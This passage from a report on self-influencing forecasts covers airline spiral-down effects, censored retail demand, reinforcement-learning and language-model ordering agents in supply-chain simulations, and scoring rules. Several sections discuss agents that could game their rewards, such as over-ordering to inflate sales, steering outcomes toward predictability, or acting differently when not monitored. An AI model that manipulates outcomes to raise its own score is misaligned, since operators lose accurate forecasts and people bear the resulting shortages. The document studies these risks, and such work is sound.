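| 17–64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 11,000 |
| 65–256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 257–1,024 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1,025 onwards | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

Each step lasts longer than the one before because the forecast uses every past flight, and the protection level drops only when lower sales make up three quarters of the record. On a daily flight, revenue would reach its minimum after about eight months.

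The airline never turns a customer away in this example, so its data are not censored. Its count of full-fare sales is correct. The mistake is to assume the count would have been the same with a different number of cheap seats.

### Where the spiral ends

Eijken restates the 2006 paper's result for the case where all customers are flexible and their number is the same on every flight. If there are fewer customers than seats, the protection level falls to zero, the worst possible value. If there are exactly as many, it stays where it started, and if there are more, it rises until everyone on board pays the full fare.

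The number of protected seats rises only if the airline counts the customers who could not get a seat. Suppose 70 customers want the 60 seats, and the airline protects 20 for full-fare customers. The first 40 customers buy cheap tickets and the other 30 ask for full-fare ones. An airline that counts requests will protect 30 seats next time, while one that counts only tickets sold will record 20 full-fare sales and protect 20 again. Censored demand prevents the airline from recovering from its mistake here, though it didn't cause the mistake.

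The direction can also depend on the fares. In another version of the model, full-fare sales are normally distributed around the current protection level. The protection level drifts down without limit if the cheap fare is more than half the full fare, and up without limit if it is less than half. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that this version is unrealistic but include it because other researchers have often assumed normally distributed demand.

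An earlier conference abstract with the same title, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), describes simulations of a 100-seat plane with three kinds of customer. About 50 people who will buy only cheap tickets arrive first, followed by about 50 flexible customers and then about 50 who will buy only full-fare tickets. The cheap fare is 70% of the full fare, and the best protection level is 95 seats. The airline wrongly believes that there are no flexible customers and that about 75 people want each fare, so without any updating it would protect 70 seats. It would then earn the equivalent of about 91 full fares per flight, five or six fewer than at the best level. When the airline instead updates the level from its own sales, the level falls to its worst value in the simulations, where a flight earns about 71 full fares, roughly 20 fewer than without updating.

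*Newsvendor-type models with decision-dependent uncertainty* (Lee, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2012) extends the analysis to other decisions of this type. It gives conditions under which the process converges, and shows that the final decision can be arbitrarily bad even though the model appears to match the data. In Eijken's example, the airline ends up forecasting no full-fare demand, protecting no seats and selling no full-fare tickets, so its sales match its forecast.

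These results come from mathematical models and simulations, so they don't show how much real airlines have lost. Kleywegt and colleagues say some practitioners already knew about the effect. One remedy is to model how customers switch between fares. Eijken added this to a common seat-control method and found in simulations that it weakened the spiral but didn't stop it completely. Eijken also warns against making the absence of a spiral the main goal, because an airline could avoid the spiral by never selling cheap tickets but might then fly with many empty seats.

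### A shop that becomes more accurate as it loses sales

In a shop with one product and one price, censored demand alone can cause a downward spiral. Suppose demand in each period is equally likely to be 80 or 120 units, and the shop throws away unsold goods. Each period, the shop forecasts the average amount it would sell with its current stock, then orders that amount for the next period.

| Order | Sales if demand is 80 | Sales if demand is 120 | Average sales | Average forecast error | Average demand lost |
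|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 90 | 80 | 90 | 85 | 5 | 15 |
| 85 | 80 | 85 | 82.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| 82.5 | 80 | 82.5 | 81.25 | 1.25 | 18.75 |
| 80 (limit) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 20 |

As the orders approach 80, the forecast appears more accurate because its error against sales shrinks to zero, while average lost sales grow to 20 units per period, a fifth of average demand. The expected squared error against actual demand doubles from 400 to 800, but the shop can't calculate this because it never sees a demand of 120.

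Like Autopilot, the program in this example isn't designed to distort its record, but a program that chose its orders to maximise accuracy would be rewarded for understocking. Any order of 80 or less, even zero, gets a perfect score because the shop sells everything it stocks.

A safety margin like Autopilot's helps if it is large enough. If the shop adds 10% to each forecast, its orders settle at about 98 and it still misses about 11 sales per period. With a 20% margin, the orders rise towards 120, a level at which the sales record shows all the demand.

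Shops often base such margins on how much sales vary, but sell-outs also hide some of the variation. In *Censored Data Forecasting*, Pedregal and Trapero (2024) simulated a year of daily orders with margins of this kind. A standard forecasting method that treated sales as demand reduced the stock after sell-outs and lost many sales. A modified version treated each sell-out as evidence that demand was at least as high as the stock and avoided the spiral. Pedregal and Trapero call the worst result unrealistic because an inventory manager would correct such low forecasts by hand, but a program that orders without supervision has nobody to make that correction.

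### Correcting the sales record

Periods with more stock can help a shop estimate the demand that sell-outs hide. Suppose the shop stocked 100 units in ten periods, selling 80 in five of them and selling out in the other five. In two more periods it stocked 130, and sold 80 in one and 120 in the other. Average sales are about 92. Demand was above 80 in six periods, and in the only one of these that didn't sell out, it was 120. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard correction for censored data, therefore assigns a demand of 120 to all six. The estimated average is then 100, which is correct.

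Airlines call this kind of correction "unconstraining". *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026) notes that bookings can understate demand when an airline closes a fare or fills the plane. Newer methods learn how much to order directly from censored sales and other data. One such method, from *Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand* (2026), did better on Walmart sales data than methods that treated sales as demand.

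Corrections can't recover demand above the highest stock the shop has ever held. If the shop never stocked more than 100 units, its record would look the same whether the higher demand was 101 or 1,000. Suppose a missed sale costs three times as much as an unsold unit. The best order then covers demand in 75% of periods, by the same reasoning as Littlewood's rule. If the record shows that 100 units are enough only half the time, the shop knows it should order more but not how much more. Hssaine and Sinclair (2024) prove in *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* that no method can guarantee the best order in this situation, even with unlimited sales data. Their method checks for the problem and, if it finds it, chooses an order that limits the worst possible loss.

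The correction can also fail when stock levels varied for a reason that wasn't recorded. If a manager ordered 130 units only when expecting a busy day, demand on those days is a poor guide to demand on other days. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (Chen, Jin and Qin, 2026) gives an example in which demand is either zero or one. The shop had stock on 40% of days, and demand was zero on half of them. If the odds of zero demand on the other days could have been up to 11 times higher or lower, the overall chance of zero demand is anywhere from 25% to 75%. The shop should place an order at one end of this range but not at the other. More records of the same kind would not narrow the range. Recording the manager's forecasts would help, as storing forecasts next to outcomes does in performative prediction.

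### Holding extra stock to learn

A shop that has settled at 80 units can learn more about demand by occasionally ordering 130. One trial has an even chance of falling in a period when demand is 80, which would reveal nothing new. With five trials, the chance of seeing at least one period of high demand is about 97%. But if demand is 80 in every period, each trial leaves 50 units unsold. The shop also has to guess how much extra to order, because a sell-out at 130 would leave the true demand unknown.

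A few trials at high stock levels can make a large difference. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (Kumar and Mouchtaki, 2026) calculates the worst-case regret of several order rules, which is the extra cost compared with the best order under the least favourable pattern of demand. Without such trials, the Kaplan–Meier rule stopped improving after a few tens of observations. Its worst-case regret fell by about 23.5% when one of 50 observations came from a trial with enough stock to reveal all demand, and by about 61% when five did. The paper's new rule had a regret only about 5% above the lowest possible with all 50 demands fully visible.

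These figures are for one set of costs and stock levels, and they don't include the cost of the trials. Kumar and Mouchtaki point out that frequent changes to orders can cause problems with suppliers, deliveries and shelf space. Many shops therefore keep their orders fairly steady, although this limits what they can learn.

### Training an agent on recorded demand

Researchers can keep the loop out of training by assuming that orders don't affect demand. A reinforcement learning program learns by trial and error to get a higher reward. An untrained program would make expensive mistakes with real goods, so researchers often train it on recorded demand.

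*Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues, 2022) sets out when this works. The only unknowns must be exogenous, meaning that the agent's actions don't affect them, at least "to a first-order approximation". For example, placing one customer's virtual machine (a simulated computer) on a particular server doesn't directly affect what customers will request next. If the rest of the system follows known rules, the agent can learn from replays without experimenting on the live system.

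Suppose the recorded demand in the shop is 80, 120, 120 and 80. An agent that orders 100 each time sells 360 units and throws away 40. One that orders 120 sells 400 and throws away 80. Demand is the same in both runs, so the agent can't learn to raise, lower or smooth it. The steering term in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's formula is zero because the agent's orders don't change the demand data.

The protection covers demand but not sales. If the agent were rewarded for accurate sales forecasts, it could still learn during replay to order 80, because its own stock limits what it sells. The reward therefore still has to reflect what the operator wants.

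In *Deep Inventory Management*, Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) used this approach at Amazon. Their agent decided how much of each product to order, and its reward was sales revenue minus purchase costs. They assumed that its orders would not affect demand, prices, purchase costs or delivery times. To correct for sell-outs, they used visits to each product's web page. If 5% of visitors bought a product while it was in stock and 400 people viewed it after it ran out, the method would add 20 units to that week's demand.

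In a replay of 19 weeks it had not trained on, the agent earned 79% of what a program with perfect knowledge of the future would have earned. A standard order rule earned 65%, but a simple adjustment raised that to 74%, which means much of the agent's advantage over the standard rule didn't require learning. The simulation assumed that suppliers always delivered every order in full. Madeka and colleagues warn that such differences from reality could cancel out the apparent gains.

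The researchers then ran a 26-week live trial on 10,000 products, randomly assigning each product to the agent or the existing system. The agent held about 12% less stock, with no detectable difference in revenue. Unlike in the replay, customers could react to the agent's orders, so the result suggests that any harm to demand from the lower stock was small over that period.

Live trials can reward an agent for influencing demand even when its training can't. If a company tests many versions of an agent and keeps the one with the highest revenue, it may select a version that happens to raise demand, even though that version did not learn to do so.

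### Later systems

*Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) added a more realistic model of how orders arrive. In a large live trial at an online retailer, the agent outperformed standard methods. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) applied Amazon's training method to cases including perishable goods and products with two suppliers.

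*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 2025, an agent trained on past demand was managing orders for every product Alibaba sold on its shopping site Tmall. When a product sold out during the day, Alibaba used the time it ran out to estimate demand for the whole day. For example, if a product usually makes 60% of its daily sales by three o'clock and sells out then after 60 sales, the estimate is 100.

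Alibaba scores the agent on a combination of the share of days that end in a sell-out and the average time that goods stay in stock, rather than on forecast accuracy. The shop that always orders 80 sells out every day, so it would get the worst possible result on the first measure but do well on the second, since it has nothing left over. How strongly the combined score discourages understocking depends on how Alibaba weights the two measures.

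Sinclair and colleagues tested a related method for placing virtual machines on servers. For each recorded series of requests, their program works out which decisions were best in hindsight, and the agent learns from those. In a simulation with 80 servers, the best version kept an average of 4.3 fewer servers running than a common placement rule. Ordinary reinforcement learning did slightly worse than the rule. Sinclair and colleagues explain that an ordinary learner needs a lot of data to discover by trial and error that its actions don't affect the requests.

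### When orders affect demand

Their tests also include airline seat control, where the agent accepts or rejects requests, each with a fixed payment. This setup leaves out the flexible customers behind the spiral-down effect, whose payment depends on which tickets the airline is still selling. An agent trained this way would not learn that offering fewer cheap tickets can make some customers pay more.

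Sell-outs can affect later demand in a shop too. Madeka and colleagues cite surveys in which 15–23% of customers were willing to wait for an out-of-stock item. If the correction adds these customers to the week of the sell-out and they buy a week later, the record counts them twice. Others may switch to a different product or stop using the shop. A replay that keeps each product's demand fixed would miss both effects. It could understate the cost of running out because it would leave out the future purchases of customers who never come back.

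Another weak point is that Madeka and colleagues treat past prices as outside the agent's control, mainly because the retailer matches its competitors' prices. But if a shop cuts prices to clear excess stock, a large order can lead to a discount, which raises demand. A replay would keep the old price and demand, so the agent would see only the unsold goods. An agent that learned from live results could discover that ordering too much raises sales. If its reward counted units sold but not the cost of the discount, it would have a reason to keep over-ordering.

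Promotions raise the same problem. Xie and colleagues include upcoming promotions in the exogenous information they give their agent. This is reasonable if the marketing team sets the calendar without looking at stock. If the team instead promotes whatever the warehouse has too much of, the agent's orders influence the promotions, and the extra sales may make the forecast behind an excessive order look accurate.

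## Language-model agents that order stock: swings and shortage warnings

Amazon's and Alibaba's ordering agents could treat demand as fixed because their customers are mostly shoppers. A wholesaler can't do this as safely, because its customers are shops whose orders depend on their own forecasts. In a chain of such companies, each one places orders based on its forecast, and its supplier then uses those orders to make its own forecast. Researchers have begun to study this by putting language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, in charge of ordering at every company in a simulated chain.

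### The beer game and the bullwhip effect

Most of these tests use a version of the beer game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. Four players run a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much beer to order from the next company up the chain, and the factory decides how much to brew. Orders and deliveries take time to arrive, and only the shop sees what customers buy. Each case typically costs 0.50 for every week it is in stock and 1.00 for every week it is owed to a customer. The players try to keep the chain's total cost low.

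A small change in what customers buy usually turns into large swings in orders by the time it reaches the factory. This is the bullwhip effect, and forecasts alone can produce it. Suppose each company's new forecast is the average of its old forecast and the latest order it received, and each aims to have three weeks of forecast demand in stock or on the way. One week, customers buy 4 cases more than usual. The shop's forecast rises by 2 and its target by 6, so it orders 10 extra cases: 4 to replace what it sold and 6 to reach the new target. The wholesaler treats those 10 cases as demand and orders 25 extra by the same rule. The distributor then orders 62.5 extra, and the factory brews about 156 extra. When customers go back to normal, the targets fall and orders drop sharply.

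Customer purchases are exogenous in this example, but every company above the shop is forecasting a quantity that other companies' forecasts have already inflated.

*The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) lists forecast updating as one of four causes of the bullwhip effect. The others are ordering in batches, price changes, and shortage gaming, in which customers order more than they need because they expect the supplier to ration its goods. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang argue that even rational managers would produce the effect, so companies should change how the supply chain works rather than try to change the managers.

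Sterman (1989), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, had earlier found that people also make the mistake of undercounting goods they have already ordered. Suppose a shop is 8 cases short, deliveries take four weeks, and each week it orders enough to close the gap it sees. If it ignores the goods on the way, it orders 8 extra cases each week, for a total of 32. If it counts 34% of them, the average for Sterman's players, it still orders about 19. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, removed the other four causes and told players how customer demand varied, but the swings persisted.

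### Good averages, unreliable runs

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language models. Each agent read a description of its own stock, unfilled orders and recent deliveries, and replied with the number of cases to order. The researchers ran each set-up 30 times and compared the results with those of student teams at Georgia Tech.

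Costs under the best set-up were 80% lower than the average student team's. That set-up used Qwen-3 4B, a small model, though an appendix table lists an older one, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. Every agent also had a limited budget and learned what customers were buying.

The students' average is an easy standard to beat. In the 20-week games, four of the 11 teams spent more than 4,700, which raised the average to 3,207, while the median team spent only 1,735. GPT-5 mini, with no extra help, averaged 2,142, a third less than the average team but more than the median one. The best set-up averaged 652, slightly less than the best team.

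Results also varied widely between runs of the same set-up. The table shows 25-week games that all had the same customer demand and instructions.

| Model, without extra help | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

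Long and colleagues compared the orders that each company placed in the same week of different runs. With Qwen-3 4B, the shop's orders barely differed between runs, but the differences grew with each step up the chain and from week to week. The researchers call this "agent bullwhip". It also appeared when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so the swings must have begun with the agents. If the shop's agent happens to order two cases too many in week 3, every company above it then works from different data than in other runs.

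In a simplified mathematical model, Long and colleagues show how far the swings can grow. λ is the weight that a company's forecast gives to the latest order, and θ is the number of weeks of demand in its stock target. Each company then multiplies the variance of the orders it receives by at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

In the earlier example, λ is 0.5 and θ is 3, so Γ is 7. Lowering λ to 0.1 reduces Γ to about 1.7, because a forecast that changes slowly passes on less of each swing. The variance in the factory's orders is then at least 8 times that of customer purchases, compared with 2,401 times before, though the larger figure is unrealistic because the model allows negative orders. Slow forecasts do less to reduce the variance caused by the agents' own inconsistency, because every company adds more of it. Even with λ at 0.1, if every agent's stock target varies at random by the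 same amount, the resulting variance in the factory's orders is at least 21 times the variance of one agent's target.

Asking the model for each order 10 or even 100 times and using the most common answer did not make the runs more consistent. Long and colleagues conclude that the agents lack a stable ordering policy, and that they overreact to unfilled orders or neglect goods already on the way. Using the most common answer also does little when two answers are almost equally common. If a model orders 8 cases 51% of the time and 12 cases 49% of the time, the most common of 100 answers will still be 12 about two times in five.

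A budget cap worked better. When the researchers limited spending to twice total customer demand, Qwen-3 4B's average cost fell by 22%, and the standard deviation fell from 26% to 12% of the average. But a real company would have to forecast demand to set the cap. If that forecast were too low, the cap would hold orders down and hide the error, as a hard limit on processor use can.

Further training gave the largest improvement. Long and colleagues trained one model on the experience of all four companies in simulated games, making decisions that led to lower costs more likely. Each company then used its own copy. The average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and the highest from 2,847 to 1,353. Training a separate model for each company on its own costs gave worse results than no training. Long and colleagues attribute the difference to learning from the whole chain's costs. But the best version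 of shared training still scored each decision on one company's costs, so combining the experience in one model may have mattered more than which costs were used for scoring.

### What the other companies can see

Telling every agent what customers had bought that week cut costs by 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick and 7% for Qwen-3 4B. Companies higher up the supply chain could then forecast from a quantity that the agents' orders did not affect, much as MongoDB's prototype forecast queries instead of processor load. But the more advanced models did worse with a five-week history and an analysis of how much demand varied than with the latest figure alone.

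Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains*, found that sharing information roughly halved the average variance of orders when the model DeepSeek-V3 ran all four companies in the supply chain. Their agents undercounted goods on order, as people do. When agents shared no information, giving a stronger model to one company upstream of the shop lowered that company's cost but raised the chain's total cost. A company that tests an ordering agent only on its own costs could therefore miss the harm the agent does to other companies.

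Some of the swings do not come from forecasting. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) adapts a classroom game about running one factory into a chain of four companies, whose final customers buy 9 to 15 units per period. The variance of the shop's orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, depending on the model and on whether a fire stopped the supplier's production. For the supplier, at the top of the chain, the variance was 13 to 179 times that of customer demand. One shop, run by GPT-6 Luna, ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. The agent had no obvious reason to order this way, since bulk orders brought no saving, but the company it ordered from had to plan for demand that seemed to stop and start.

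Amar's tests also show how hard it is to measure such swings. In one game with the fire, the variance at the supplier was 8 times that of customer demand. When Amar repeated the game with the same demand and instructions, the variance was 134 times that of demand. In an early round, 22 of the 288 requests to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed, and the software recorded each failure as an order of zero, which made the agents' orders look more erratic than they were. Amar later recorded failures separately and recommends using far more demand sequences than the study's three.

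### An accurate warning of a typhoon

In these games, the agents had to interpret changes in demand. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) instead gave agents an accurate forecast of an event their orders could not affect. The supply chain runs from an overseas factory through a port to an importer, a wholesaler and a shop. Customers buy between 0 and 8 units a day, with an average of 4. An approaching typhoon may close the port for three days.

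| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | A warning gives a 50% chance that the port will close |
| 12 | Last day on which the importer can order goods that will arrive before a closure |
| 15 | An update changes the chance to 70% or 30% |
| 16 | The authorities announce whether the port will close |
| 17–19 | The port is closed, or stays open |
| 20 | A closed port reopens, but takes until about day 31 to clear the waiting goods |

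Joo and colleagues based the storm on records from 136 ports during 240 typhoons. Port traffic fell sharply in 46% of cases where a storm passed within 400 km, a figure they rounded up to 50%.

The stated chances are correct. When the scenarios are weighted by their likelihood, the port closes 70% of the time after a 70% update and 30% of the time after a 30% update. Orders don't affect the storm's schedule, so the agents cannot make the warning more or less accurate. If a warning raises costs, the cause must be how the agents respond to it.

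### How much extra to order

Joo and colleagues compared the agents with a simple rule. Under this rule, each company has a stock target and every day orders enough to bring its stock, plus goods on order and minus unfilled orders, back to that target. The importer loses about 12 units in a three-day closure, so one way to respond to a warning is to raise its target by that loss multiplied by the chance of a closure. The target would rise by 6 units after the first warning, when the chance is 50%, and to 8.4 units above normal if the chance rises to 70%.

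Even the full buffer is slightly too large. Over 1,000 simulated demand sequences, it raised the average cost by 0.9, while a buffer half that size lowered it by 6.3. The chain's average cost is about 650, so acting on the warning saved about 1% at best. An unnecessary buffer costs money to store, and the factory can't fill a sudden extra order immediately.

When all four companies added the full buffer, the cost rose by 62.8. Before the port closed, the shop and the wholesaler drew stock from the importer, which needed it most.

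Joo and colleagues then tested four language models on the first ten demand sequences, with and without warnings. The same model ran all four companies in a chain, but each company's agent saw only that company's records. The extra orders in the table are those placed from day 11 to day 15 when the update raised the chance of a closure to 70%. The full-buffer rule ordered 14 extra units in that case.

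| Model | Extra units ordered | Rise in average cost from the warning | Demand sequences with a higher cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 12.5 | 17.0 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 25.7 | 26.3 | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.1 | 169.4 | 10 of 10 |

When the update lowered the chance of a typhoon to 30%, Opus ordered almost four times as much extra stock as the full-buffer rule, the highest ratio in the study. The cost increases for Terra and Sol could be due to random variation, but those for Opus and Sonnet are very unlikely to be. On these ten sequences, the typhoon added an average of 27.6 to the costs of a chain that followed the simple rule without a warning. The warning itself added more than that for Opus and Sonnet.

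Each extra order could look reasonable on its own. On day 11, a Sonnet agent running the shop wrote that a possible closure "argues for ordering slightly above the mean demand". But four companies could order extra on each of five days, and none could cancel an order. By the time the update arrived, Opus had ordered 37.3 extra units.

In normal weather, however, all four models' orders varied less on average than customer demand at every company. One possible reason is that Joo and colleagues told every agent the range of customer demand, so companies further up the supply chain from the shop didn't have to infer it from the orders they received. But Croson and Donohue's players also knew the range and still produced swings, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

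### When preparations cause the shortage

Sonnet ordered fewer extra units than Opus but lost almost three times as much, because it ordered them later. Only 27% of its extra orders came on days 11 and 12, when the importer could still get goods through the port in time, compared with 38–51% for the other models. From day 16 to day 19, Sonnet's companies also ordered 30.8 units more than they did in a closure without a warning, while the other models' companies ordered fewer.

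The way the agents counted goods on order helps to explain this. When deciding how much to order, the agents run by Terra, Sol and Opus took into account between 47% and 90% of the goods already on order, more than Sterman's players did. Sonnet's importer counted 27% and its wholesaler 13%, while its shop and factory tended to order more when more goods were on the way. With only four models, the study can't show that undercounting caused the loss. Joo and colleagues suggest a test in which each agent also sees its stock and goods on order as one total. Showing the total may not help, since Long and colleagues found that information about goods on the way often made the bullwhip effect worse.

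When the update pointed to a closure and the port closed, Sonnet's wholesaler had already drained the importer's stock by ordering heavily, and the importer could not restock through the closed port. The importer's unfilled orders, summed over the days they waited, tripled from 63.7 to 191.3. The warning about the port was as accurate as ever, but the response to it made the importer's shortage much worse. A forecast of that shortage would have been endogenous and partly self-fulfilling, because acting on it would have meant ordering still more from the importer.

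The other models did not produce this result. After the same warning and closure, Terra and Sol had fewer unfilled orders than without a warning, but storing the extra goods cost slightly more than this saved. False alarms, in which the port stayed open and the extra stock had no use, accounted for between 44% and 90% of each model's loss.

Ten demand sequences are enough to detect a large loss but not a small gain, and even the best simple rule's savings could be due to chance. Every run used the same typhoon and the same form of instructions. The models also ran at a low reasoning setting, which limits how much they work through a problem before answering. More reasoning might help an agent notice which orders could still arrive in time. The port carried only this chain's goods, so the chain's own orders lengthened the queue after the port reopened, an effect that would be smaller in a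 busy port.

### Warnings of drug shortages

Companies that respond to a shortage warning can add to the shortage and make the warning inaccurate, whereas a port warning can stay accurate however they respond. *ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) simulates how language-model agents respond to warnings of drug shortages. One agent represents the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), another buys for a group of hospitals, and two to ten others run competing manufacturers.

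Each period lasts three months. Manufacturers sometimes lose part of their capacity, and the FDA agent learns how many have problems but not how much they can still produce. It decides whether to make a public announcement. The manufacturers then choose whether to pay for more capacity, which is ready in the next period, and the hospitals choose how much to order.

Cui and colleagues compared a policy where the FDA agent makes announcements only after a shortage has appeared with one where it also gives early warnings. Early warnings raised the hospitals' average stockpiling from 7.7% to 16.9%. Storing an extra unit costs a hospital 0.1 and lacking one costs 1.1, so ordering too much seemed safer than ordering too little. Total supply hardly changed, because manufacturers were unsure whether the extra demand would last and did not expand.

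Warnings can increase the recorded shortage or create one. Suppose patients need 100 units, manufacturers can produce 100, and an early warning leads hospitals to order 117. ShortageSim defines a shortage as orders minus supply, so it records a shortage of 17, although no manufacturer has lost capacity and the hospitals receive enough for every patient. The FDA agent receives this figure before its next announcement and may treat it as proof that the warning was correct.

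This does not mean that more patients go without medicine. ShortageSim has one buyer for all the hospitals, so one hospital's stockpile cannot deprive another. Cui and colleagues say that early warnings also made shortages harder to resolve, but their figures for this comparison cover only stockpiling and supply. In a real market, where hospitals compete for the same deliveries, hoarding could do more harm.

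The hospitals' agent may also simply have followed its instructions, which were to stockpile only when it saw credible signs of a shortage, such as FDA alerts. The instructions also suggested ordering 10–20% more than usual when there were early warning signs, and the average of 16.9% falls within that range.

### How closely the simulation matches real shortages

Cui and colleagues tested ShortageSim against 51 real shortages that ended after an average of about six quarters. In 11 of them, a manufacturer had stopped making the drug. With GPT-4o, the simulated shortages in this group lasted 4.5% longer on average than the real ones. When GPT-4o instead predicted the whole course of each shortage in a single answer, the predicted shortages were 28.3% too short. With three other models, the simulated shortages ranged from 35.8% too short to 19.1% too long on average.

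The FDA's records gave no cause for the other 40 shortages. For these, the simulated shortages were 34.8% too short, a larger error than the single answer's 23.1%. The comparison of early warnings with later announcements used these 40 cases, which the simulation fits poorly.

The close match for the first 11 cases is also less impressive than it looks. Cui and colleagues ran each simulation only for as long as the real shortage had lasted. If the simulated shortage had not ended by then, they recorded it as one quarter longer than the real one, regardless of how long it would have continued. For a real shortage of six quarters, the simulation could therefore overestimate the length by at most 17%, although it could underestimate it by much more.

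This affects another result. When the FDA agent could not make announcements, the average error for the 11 cases rose from 4.5% to 19.1%, with the simulated shortages lasting too long. Since the cases averaged about six quarters, 19.1% is close to the highest value possible, which suggests that most of these shortages had not ended when the simulation stopped. Announcements seem to have helped in these cases by encouraging manufacturers to expand. Without them, hospitals still stockpiled after receiving less than they had ordered, but manufacturers became more cautious about adding capacity.

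Real shops also stock up when they expect a shortage. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* (2019) analyses 1,370 days of records from 73 stores with a single supplier. When the supplier ran low, stores rushed to build up their stocks, which raised the study's measures of the bullwhip effect by 6–19%. This makes it more plausible that shortage warnings lead to hoarding outside simulations, although we can't infer from these data how language models would behave.

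### What the agents were trying to achieve

None of these experiments rewarded an agent for an accurate forecast. Joo and colleagues told their agents to minimise the whole chain's cost, and Long and colleagues' agents also tried to keep costs down. In ShortageSim, manufacturers pursue profit, the hospitals' agent balances cost against the risk to patients, and the FDA agent tries to prevent or shorten shortages. The agents' orders changed what other companies had to forecast. The experiments therefore show that agents can amplify a forecast by acting on it, but they do not test whether an agent would manipulate an outcome to improve its forecasting score.

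MANGO Arena comes closer to testing misconduct, though not this kind. Each company's score was its final cash plus the value of its stock, and filling less than 90% of its customer's orders disqualified it. The rules banned side payments and agreements that would hurt customers. Agents could post public messages and mostly used them to share information about stock, orders or forecasts, which the rules allowed.

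Amar found few breaches. Apart from failed requests, the software blocked at most 7 of each model's 288 decisions, nearly all of them orders that the company couldn't afford. A keyword search found no offers of side payments, but it could have missed offers that were worded differently, and the game gave agents no way to transfer money. The agents also knew that the software recorded violations. Amar plans to compare how they behave when they don't know this, and to let them pay one another.

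ShortageSim could test for manipulation if researchers rewarded its FDA agent for correct shortage forecasts, because hoarding after a warning could then help make the forecast come true and raise the agent's score.

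## Scoring rules for forecasters who can influence the outcome

Rewarding ShortageSim's FDA agent for correct forecasts would require a scoring rule. Probability forecasts are usually scored with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The proof that such rules reward honesty assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. If an announcement can start or prevent a shortage, an honest forecast may no longer score best, and some honest forecasts score better than others.

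### Why honesty normally pays

The best-known proper rule for yes-or-no questions is squared error, or the Brier score. Count a shortage as 1 and no shortage as 0. The penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. If the chance of a shortage is p and the forecast is f, the expected penalty is

(p − f)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the penalty for misstating the probability. The second measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and is highest when p is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. If the forecast can't change p, the forecaster controls only the first term, and reporting f = p reduces it to zero. When the chance of a shortage is 30%, the expected penalty is 0.21 for an honest forecast and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

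Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that most work on scoring rules assumes that the forecaster does not influence the outcome. They cite a 1956 paper by John McCarthy that states this assumption explicitly.

### A reward for causing shortages

Now suppose buyers act on the forecast. If the forecaster announces a 95% chance of a shortage, buyers stockpile, and a shortage follows 95% of the time. If it announces 30%, buyers stay calm, and a shortage follows 30% of the time. Both forecasts are honest and self-consistent, so the first term is zero for each. The expected penalty is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the first forecast and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the second. A forecaster judged only on accuracy would therefore announce 95%, although this more than triples the chance of a shortage.

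Squared error gives the lowest expected penalty when the outcome is easiest to predict, whether or not the operator wants that outcome. A forecast of 5% that kept buyers calm enough to make shortages that rare would also have an expected penalty of 0.0475.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) describes a similar problem with a model that predicts share prices. If the model forecasts a fall and its owners sell in response, the sales can cause the fall. Shareholders would rather the price went up, but anyone who believes the forecast still does better by selling. Similarly, each buyer who expects a shortage has a reason to stockpile, even though all of them would be better off if nobody did. People can therefore help a forecast come true even when they dislike the outcome.

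### Why the best-scoring forecast is rarely honest

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that the forecast with the best expected score usually isn't self-consistent, meaning that it doesn't match the probability of the event once the forecast is made. Suppose a forecast of 30% leads to a 30% chance of a shortage, and each percentage point cut from the forecast lowers that chance by 0.2 points because buyers stockpile slightly less.

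If the forecaster says 29%, the chance falls to 29.8%. The forecast is then 0.8 points too low, which adds 0.000064 to the expected penalty. But the outcome also becomes slightly more predictable, which subtracts about 0.0008, more than twelve times as much. A small misstatement adds very little to the penalty because the rule squares it, while the reduction from a more predictable outcome grows in proportion to the change in the forecast. Lowering the forecast keeps reducing the expected penalty until the forecast reaches 23.3%, when the actual chance is 28.7%.

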